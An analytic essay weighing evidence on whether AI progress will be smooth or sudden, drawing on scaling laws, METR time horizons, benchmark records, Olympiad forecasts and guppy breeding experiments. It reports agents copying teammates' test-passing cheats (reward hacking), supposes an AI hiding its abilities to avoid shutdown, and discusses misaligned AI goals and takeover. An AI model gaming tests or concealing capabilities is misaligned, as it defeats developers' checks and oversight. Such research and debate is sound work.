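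Agents that work together may cheat much more than the same agents alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. On a new problem, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Sharing work is one way AI systems could accumulate knowledge as human cultures do, but in these experiments it also spread ways of passing a test without solving the problem.

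### How these gaps compare with evolution's

Christiano attributes the gap between fitness and technology to what selection favoured. The gap between commits and releases looks large, but it is of a different kind. If Demirer and colleagues are right, releases lag mainly because people can't review and ship software as fast as AI can write it. The coding ability already exists, and it is close to what customers want.

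The gap is also too small for Christiano's explanation. On a logarithmic scale, releases rose about a quarter as much as commits. If we treat this loosely as an overlap of 0.25 in the earlier breeder's equation example, selecting only for the neglected trait would make it improve four times as fast. That would be a noticeable acceleration, but with an overlap of 0.01, which seems closer to what Christiano has in mind for foraging and engineering, the trait would improve a hundred times as fast.

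Cheating is a closer match in kind, because training can reward it directly even though nobody wants it. But developers can notice the problem and change the training, whereas nobody could redirect natural selection towards technology. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, though differences in size and design may explain part of the gap. Such corrections support Christiano's distinction between a single training run and the field, since a company can fix a target that gradient descent would have kept optimising for.

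However, companies can correct only what they can measure, and it is much easier to score a program against tests than to score a choice of research question, whose value may not be clear for years. Current training improves this kind of judgement mostly indirectly, through easier tasks. This is where it most resembles evolution, since an ape's skill at copying others might also have been worth little to the ape itself but a great deal to its remote descendants. If developers found a good way to train long-range judgement directly, it could improve much faster than before. Developers already want this judgement and pay people who have it, so the sudden change would have to come from a new training method.

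## Has AI progress been smooth on the measures developers pursue?

Christiano expects smooth progress on whatever measure a process optimises. People can check this prediction for AI because developers have spent years trying to raise scores that researchers recorded. Only a discontinuity would count directly against it. Progress that is faster than people forecast would not, because the forecasts may have been bad, and neither would acceleration, in which the trend gets steeper over time.

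### How often technologies jump

When AI Impacts first judged that jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare, it had verified only about five. It then searched more widely, using the procedure in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years a new record's gain would have taken on the earlier trend, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine raises it to 800, the gain of 200 is worth 100 years of earlier progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

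AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of 38 trends. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because they deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. Many of the jumps were unsurprising because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to show a clear trend. The researchers found only ten events in history that produced a jump of more than a century's progress and broke clearly with an established trend. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

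The researchers also sorted the trends by how close each measure comes to what people were trying to achieve:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over ten years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
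| Other | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Jumps were common in features that were desirable but not the main purpose of the work, and uncommon in measures close to that purpose, roughly as Christiano's principle predicts. In the most extreme example, nuclear weapons, energy per weight of explosive jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress. AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though its evidence on cost is weak. With only six performance trends, the pattern is suggestive at best.

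Two of the case studies concern AI. The ratings of the best chess programs contain no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The researchers also found no such jump in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition and set off the boom in deep learning, but they had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Ten years is a very high threshold for a fast-moving field. If a measure doubles every seven months, a single advance would have to multiply it by more than 100,000 to qualify, so a fair test of recent AI has to look for much smaller jumps.

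### Smooth in computing power, but not always in time

A language model's training loss is its average error at predicting the next word, and it follows a remarkably regular pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, if developers choose the model's size well, the loss falls as a power law in computing power:

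L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, using ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent, whatever the starting amount. Developers can therefore train a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. Later versions of the law add a constant for the part of the text that no model could predict.

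Scaling laws are good evidence for Christiano's principle because they describe the loss, which is the quantity gradient descent reduces. But they relate loss to computing power rather than time. If a company stops scaling up for a while and then catches up, its models' loss can fall abruptly from one year to the next and still follow the scaling law.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a sudden acceleration in the company's loss that began around March. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it completed around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing.

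If gw is right, the kink isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the years that passed without progress. It still counts against Christiano's view. He expects few overhangs in a field full of companies that want better products, yet one of the richest of those companies apparently built up an overhang for two years. Competition could weaken this objection, since the best model available to the public may improve steadily while individual companies stall and catch up.

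### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Few customers care about training loss, and what models can do could change abruptly even while loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when performance rose steeply. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

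In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the apparent jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. More than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, so a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as random letters. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3 models improved gradually at arithmetic as their size increased. They also made image-processing networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing harsh scoring rules.

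This effect can be strong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The probability of success is the per-step success rate raised to the twentieth power.

| Reliability per step | Average steps correct | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 98% |

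If a task has 20 steps and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 percent adds fewer than two correct steps on average, but it raises the chance of getting every step right from 12 to 82 percent. Someone who measured only whether the model completed the task could easily think it had acquired a new ability.

However, harsh scoring is sometimes appropriate. A tax return with one wrong figure may be worthless to the person filing it, in which case the steep curve is the one that matters. But a steep rise can still be continuous. If a task has 20 steps, and each new model halves an error rate that starts at 10 percent per step, success on the whole task rises from 12 percent to 36, 60 and then 78 percent. The rise is spread over several models, and observers could predict it from the error rates.

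Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, a run tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, with little in between. Larger networks succeeded more often, and the probability of success changed continuously with size, but a series with one network of each size could show either a leap or a smooth rise. A company that can afford only one enormous training run at a time sees only one such series, so its next model could surprise it even if the average over many runs would not.

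### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are the best long-run record of what AI agents can do. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them, and AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A version of the calculation that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their baseline fits the curve

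ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β, which is the same for all agents, measures how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β). If α rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can manage, not how long it works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

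GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 5 hours and 20 minutes. The growth rate depends on where the trend line starts, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

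Progress on this measure has clearly accelerated. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, links the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. By that figure, the pace had not returned to the older trend, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

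One of the largest steps in the series surprised Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative.

AI Impacts measures a step like this by how far ahead of the previous trend it is. An increase from 5.3 to 12 hours is 1.17 doublings, which would take 229 days at the rate since 2019. The two models came out about 76 days apart, so the new one was five months ahead of that trend, and one month ahead of the trend since 2024. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have been less than two years ahead of the trend since 2019.

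The trend one assumes also affects how abrupt progress looks over the whole period. AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none larger than ten years of progress when it assumed a curve that keeps steepening. Measured against the 196-day trend, AI models have gained a little over two extra years of progress since GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, but they did so over many models rather than in a single advance.

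Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons could reach 8 hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and running much bigger training runs. The best model, GPT-5, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, included a curve on which models would complete 4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes. *tdko's shortform* treats this as strong evidence against the curve.

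### How far to trust the curve

A task's difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI that improved steadily would seem to speed up while its time horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes. This might explain part of the acceleration after GPT-4, but not the fast growth since early 2025, when the best models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

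The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

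The record is least reliable for the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 set has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, but METR had actual human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is only about five weeks of progress. But with measurements this uncertain, a real jump equal to a few months of progress among the newest models could go unnoticed.

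Time horizons have grown much more slowly when models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and that this horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the recent acceleration came from training models to reason at length and act in many steps, which developers have pursued hard since 2024.

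### A possible jump in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI system together, so it can compare systems that took different tests. The index's points have no natural meaning, unlike the minutes of human work in METR's measure, but it covers a wider range of abilities. In December 2025 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. METR's trend also steepened at about that time.

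The best candidate for a jump is Anthropic's Mythos, first released as a preview in spring 2026. A graph in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tracks Anthropic's models on a similar index, and METR rejected the idea that a single jump explains the recent scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits the points quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times the earlier slope. But the graph contains few models, and a line with two free slopes and a step can fit almost any short series. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The possible change of slope matters whether or not there was a jump, because it might reflect AI speeding up AI research.

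Scores have risen most dramatically on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25 percent, although the version it released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent in Epoch's test. By September 2026 models had reached 94 percent. The writer Benjamin Todd, more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, says in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) that he had predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026.

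Smooth progress could produce a miss of 62 percentage points, because percentages exaggerate changes in the middle of the scale. When an ability improves steadily, the score usually follows an S-shaped curve, because the model solves almost nothing at first, then most of the problems in quick succession, until only the hardest are left. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), straightens this curve. On that scale, 2 percent is −3.9, 32 percent is −0.8 and 94 percent is 2.8. If the score had risen along a straight line over the 22 months, it would have passed 32 percent about a year before it reached 94. Todd's forecast would then have been about 15 months too slow, without any jump in ability. This line uses only two points, so it doesn't show whether progress was in fact smooth.

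Benchmarks like these may also be poor measures of how useful models are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are more than 30 times those for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

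### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an event that their theories predicted differently, but they eventually found one. In early 2022 they recorded their odds that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

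Yudkowsky made the better forecast, giving the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did. An observer who started with equal confidence in their ways of predicting AI should now favour Yudkowsky's by at least two to one. This is a modest update from a single event. Christiano had also put 4 percent on an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

The result is better evidence that progress was fast than that it was discontinuous. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold, though they took up to three days on some problems that students have to finish within hours. So a slightly worse version came a year earlier, as Christiano's theory implies. He was wrong about when AI would reach gold, and trusting in smooth trends may have made him too cautious.

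Christiano can fairly claim that nobody has found a jump in AI worth even a few years of progress on a measure that developers were already pursuing and that had a well-established trend. If AI had repeated the human pattern at the scale some of his critics imagined, these records would probably show a jump. Yudkowsky can fairly claim that people who extrapolated trends expected too little progress, and that a smooth record can't rule out a threshold that AI hasn't reached. But that last point would be true after any number of smooth years, so the record isn't evidence for a threshold.

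### Has world output begun to take off?

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

Neither has happened so far, so the test can't yet favour either side. World output is still growing far too slowly to double even in four years, and AI that can do a week's work in software has not yet made a visible difference to it.

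Yudkowsky doubts that economic output will ever be a good test of whether AI progress is smooth. Governments could delay the use of AI in fields such as driving until long after the technology works, and an AI that wanted to avoid being shut down could hide what it can do. Output might then grow slowly before rising suddenly, even if the technology had improved smoothly.

The criterion is also less demanding than "slow takeoff" suggests. Suppose the annual growth rate doubles every year, from 3.1 percent to 6.3, 12.5, 25, 50 and finally 100 percent. Output grows by a factor of about 2.2 in the four years before the last, so Christiano is right, even though the economy takes only five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year. If the growth rate instead triples every year, from 3.7 percent to 11, 33 and 100 percent, output grows by a factor of only about 1.6 in the four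 years before the last, and he is wrong. In the first year of acceleration, the growth rates on the two paths differ by about five percentage points.

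## Is selective breeding a closer comparison?

A dairy farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk relies on inheritance, as natural selection does, but the farmer chooses which trait to select for. AI developers also choose what to train for, so some people think AI training is more like selective breeding than natural selection.

Christiano is one of them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's views, he calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for machine learning, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the training. He was writing about whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intend, but breeding is also a useful test case for the pace of progress. Christiano attributes the sudden rise of humans to a change in what selection favoured. A breeder can select for the same ability, equally strongly,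 throughout an experiment. If that ability still improved suddenly, a change in what selection favoured couldn't explain it, and the landscape itself would have to be steep.

Breeders also control the surroundings. Dogs adapted to homes, farms and hunts that people arranged, and AI developers similarly choose the text a model learns from and the tasks it practises. The comparison fits less well for the size of the steps. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to be born, and can then only keep or reject the whole animal. AI developers can use ten times as much computing power for the next model, or change its design. No dog is ever born with ten times the usual number of neurons, so nobody can breed from one. A breeder might therefore need many small steps to make a gain that AI developers would make in one.

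### Breeding monkeys for civilisation

In their exchange about Christiano's argument, Ngo asked Shah to imagine people breeding animals like monkeys, always selecting the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Shah thought the monkeys' progress would be much more continuous than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be fairly similar. Ngo chose monkeys rather than chimpanzees because a sharp rise might already be unavoidable by the time a species resembles a chimpanzee.

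He also suggested a smaller version, in which people select moderately hard for the beginnings of culture for about 100,000 years, much less time than separates humans from chimpanzees. If many species would acquire some culture without first needing larger brains or better social skills, then Christiano is right that there is an easy improvement evolution hasn't made. If they wouldn't, other abilities have to come first, and even a breeder selecting for culture from the start would see little of it for a long time.

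Shah gave his answer on the condition that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture. If they rewarded only civilisation itself, every monkey in the first generation would score zero and the breeders would be choosing at random. But breeders who reward early signs are selecting for a proxy, such as how accurately a monkey copies what it sees. Copying could improve by the same amount every generation while culture spread slowly at first and then suddenly, as in the earlier arithmetic of skills passed from pupil to pupil. Shah could therefore be right that the breeders' score would rise steadily, even if Ngo is right that civilisation would develop suddenly.

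AI developers depend less on such early signs. A language model that can't do research can still answer customers' questions, so its developers can train for usefulness directly, long before the model can do science. A monkey that copies slightly better than its parents is still of no practical use to its breeder. This is a reason to expect the economic value of AI to rise more evenly than the monkeys' technology would, even if the landscape were the same.

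### Guppies with larger brains

Nobody will run the monkey experiment, but biologists have bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for larger and smaller brains. *A larger brain confers a benefit* describes how researchers started with three populations of 75 breeding pairs, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches first. They compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length, because selecting on brain weight alone might have produced bigger fish. Offspring of the top fifth of pairs founded three large-brained lines, and offspring of the bottom fifth founded three small-brained ones. The researchers repeated the selection in each generation.

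Brain size responded quickly to selection. After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains 9 percent larger than the small-brained fish, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6 percent after four generations and about 12.5 percent in the fifth, while *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports a difference of about 15.4 percent for females. The gap therefore grew by about 4.5 percentage points per generation over the first two generations and about 2.3 per generation over the next two. These figures come from different samples of fish, but they show no sign that brain growth sped up under steady selection.

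*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of whether guppies could learn to use number as a cue. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of the tank and a card with four at the other, and fed each fish only at the end with its assigned number. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded where the fish swam first. After two generations of selection, trained females from the large-brained lines did better than those from the small-brained lines.

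The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred one of the cards. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish got no other food and all of them ate every day. Untrained fish from the same lines also showed no clear difference in which card they preferred. In a later experiment, large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. The replies deal well with the specific objections, but a fish can do better at a task for many reasons besides general intelligence.

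A harder test shows more clearly what the extra brain tissue did. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, trained 96 females from the seventh generation to find food under either a red or a yellow disc. After 30 trials they switched the rewarded colour, and they did this ten times in all. An animal that works out the general rule, to change colours as soon as the old one stops yielding food, should recover faster after each switch, as some species do.

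Large-brained guppies learned faster within each round. They also seemed to remember the old colour better after a two-day break, which made them choose wrongly more often on the first trial after a switch. But neither group worked out the rule, and both made more errors as the switches continued. Boussard and colleagues conclude that brain size differences this large affect learning and memory, but are too small to produce the more efficient strategies found in some other species. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports that five generations of breeding for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of a fish's brain, produced a difference of about 10 percent but did not change how groups of fish moved.

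These results fit a smooth landscape, but they would also fit one with a threshold at larger brain sizes. If the large-brained lines accounted for half of a 15 percent difference after five generations, and kept growing by 1.5 percent per generation, they would need about 74 generations to triple their brain size, roughly the step from a great ape to a human. They probably couldn't keep up that pace, because the fast response suggests that selection mostly acted on gene variants that wild guppies already carried, and such variation runs out. The learning tests also compare only two groups, large-brained and small-brained. Any two points fit a straight line, so we can't tell whether ability rises evenly with brain size, even within the range tested.

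The guppy experiments also help explain why evolution might leave an improvement unused. Kotrschal and colleagues found that the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) found that they also lived 22 percent less long than small-brained fish under safe laboratory conditions. Wild guppies carried enough variation for selective breeding to produce noticeably larger brains within a few generations, but natural selection in their home river had not favoured larger brains. Better learning probably didn't make up for the disadvantages there, although Boussard and colleagues cite evidence that large-brained guppies survive better around predators.

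This supports Christiano's view that the rarity of high intelligence is little evidence that it was hard to evolve. However, this is evidence about brain weight in a fish, not about culture in apes, which is the ability in dispute. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". Aiello is an anthropologist known for the idea that shrinking guts allowed human ancestors to evolve larger brains. Boussard and colleagues mention that mice bred for large brains have also outperformed small-brained mice, so at least the learning result isn't unique to guppies.

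### Would an AI want what its breeders want?

Christiano's own breeding example concerns motives: he thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that if the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the breeding, it would break down only far beyond current human abilities. Dogs are the nearest real example. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, but dogs have never been cleverer than their breeders, so they don't provide evidence about whether the method would work on animals that were.

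He was responding to an argument that uses evolution to predict what AI will want. An early version is in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about passing on their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets once sweets hurt their chances of passing on those genes. Selection instead gave our ancestors a liking for sex and sweet food, which at the time tended to lead to more surviving children. People later invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which let them satisfy those desires without the children or the calories.

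In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI training will have a similar result. Training rewards behaviour, and the system may develop motives nobody intended. As the AI becomes more capable, it finds new ways to satisfy them. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's conclusion that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

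The philosopher William MacAskill objects that developers will be trying to produce AI that has particular values even in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution had no such aim. Developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can also shape its behaviour in much finer detail than evolution could, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from seeking power, which evolution often favoured.

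Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, thinks this misses the analogy's purpose. He takes it to illustrate only that a single training run can have a complicated and poorly understood effect on preferences. In his view, the book's bleak conclusion also requires that some of the resulting problems are hard to notice or repair, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected at length, corrected itself or built other AIs. The differences MacAskill points to mostly concern what developers can do between runs. A critic replied that the book doesn't draw this distinction so carefully, which seems fair. But if Gillen is right about the structure of the argument, the example of contraception does little to support its conclusion. Whether developers can find and fix unwanted motives depends on their tests and repairs, and human evolution involved nothing comparable that could serve as evidence.

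Pope would compare AI training to learning within a lifetime instead of to evolution. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a taste for it, while developers can penalise behaviour they dislike as soon as it appears. Pope also argues that each person's brain learns afresh from the world it grows up in, so an ancient and a modern human are more like two separate training runs than one trained model placed in a new environment.

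Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also prefer the comparison with lifetime learning, because gradient descent, like a learning brain, directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. They give the example of a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, and say the child will very probably come to agree. This is a good reply to the claim that training has unpredictable results in general, but it is less reassuring about the details, since children also learn to look obedient while doing as they please. Unlike developers, parents can't choose which experiences a child's brain finds rewarding. Breeders do set the reward, so breeding is the closer match for who decides what training favours, though lifetime learning is the closer match for how finely training works.

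Choosing the reward still doesn't determine every trait that training produces. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the breeding comparison with the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can hardly tell orange from green, so selection hid them only from their prey. Breeders have had similar trouble with pugs, whose flat faces make it hard for them to breathe. Researchers selected the guppies only for relative brain size, under controlled conditions, but *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) found that brain size was genetically linked to a "proactive" personality, which means a tendency to be bold and quick to explore. The breeder's equation represents such side effects as covariances. They make unintended traits likely, but they don't show that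 the traits will be dangerous or that developers will fail to notice them.

The forecasts about goals and pace rest on different features of evolution, so an objection to one may not affect the other. MacAskill's objection is about control over values. Even if developers could shape an AI's motives perfectly, its abilities might still leap, because the steepness of the landscape doesn't depend on the AI's motives. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill expects "massive acceleration". His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will take one year.

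Christiano's reply to the chimp–human gap argument has the opposite effect. If selection began to favour technological ability late, the speed of the human rise is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. But people would still use contraception even if our ancestors had become intelligent at a steady rate over 500 million years. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a story about people who try to enslave dragons, which can burn their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow up.

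Barnett and colleagues reply that slow growth would matter a great deal, because developers could notice and correct problems while AI systems were powerful enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over. They compare AI systems at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. So pace affects how much time people have to correct bad goals, even though evolution's lessons about pace and goals are separate. Christiano accepts that developers can learn a lot from experiments during gradual progress, but he doesn't expect that to be enough. He argues that companies can probably build valuable products without solving the problem of AI goals, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.
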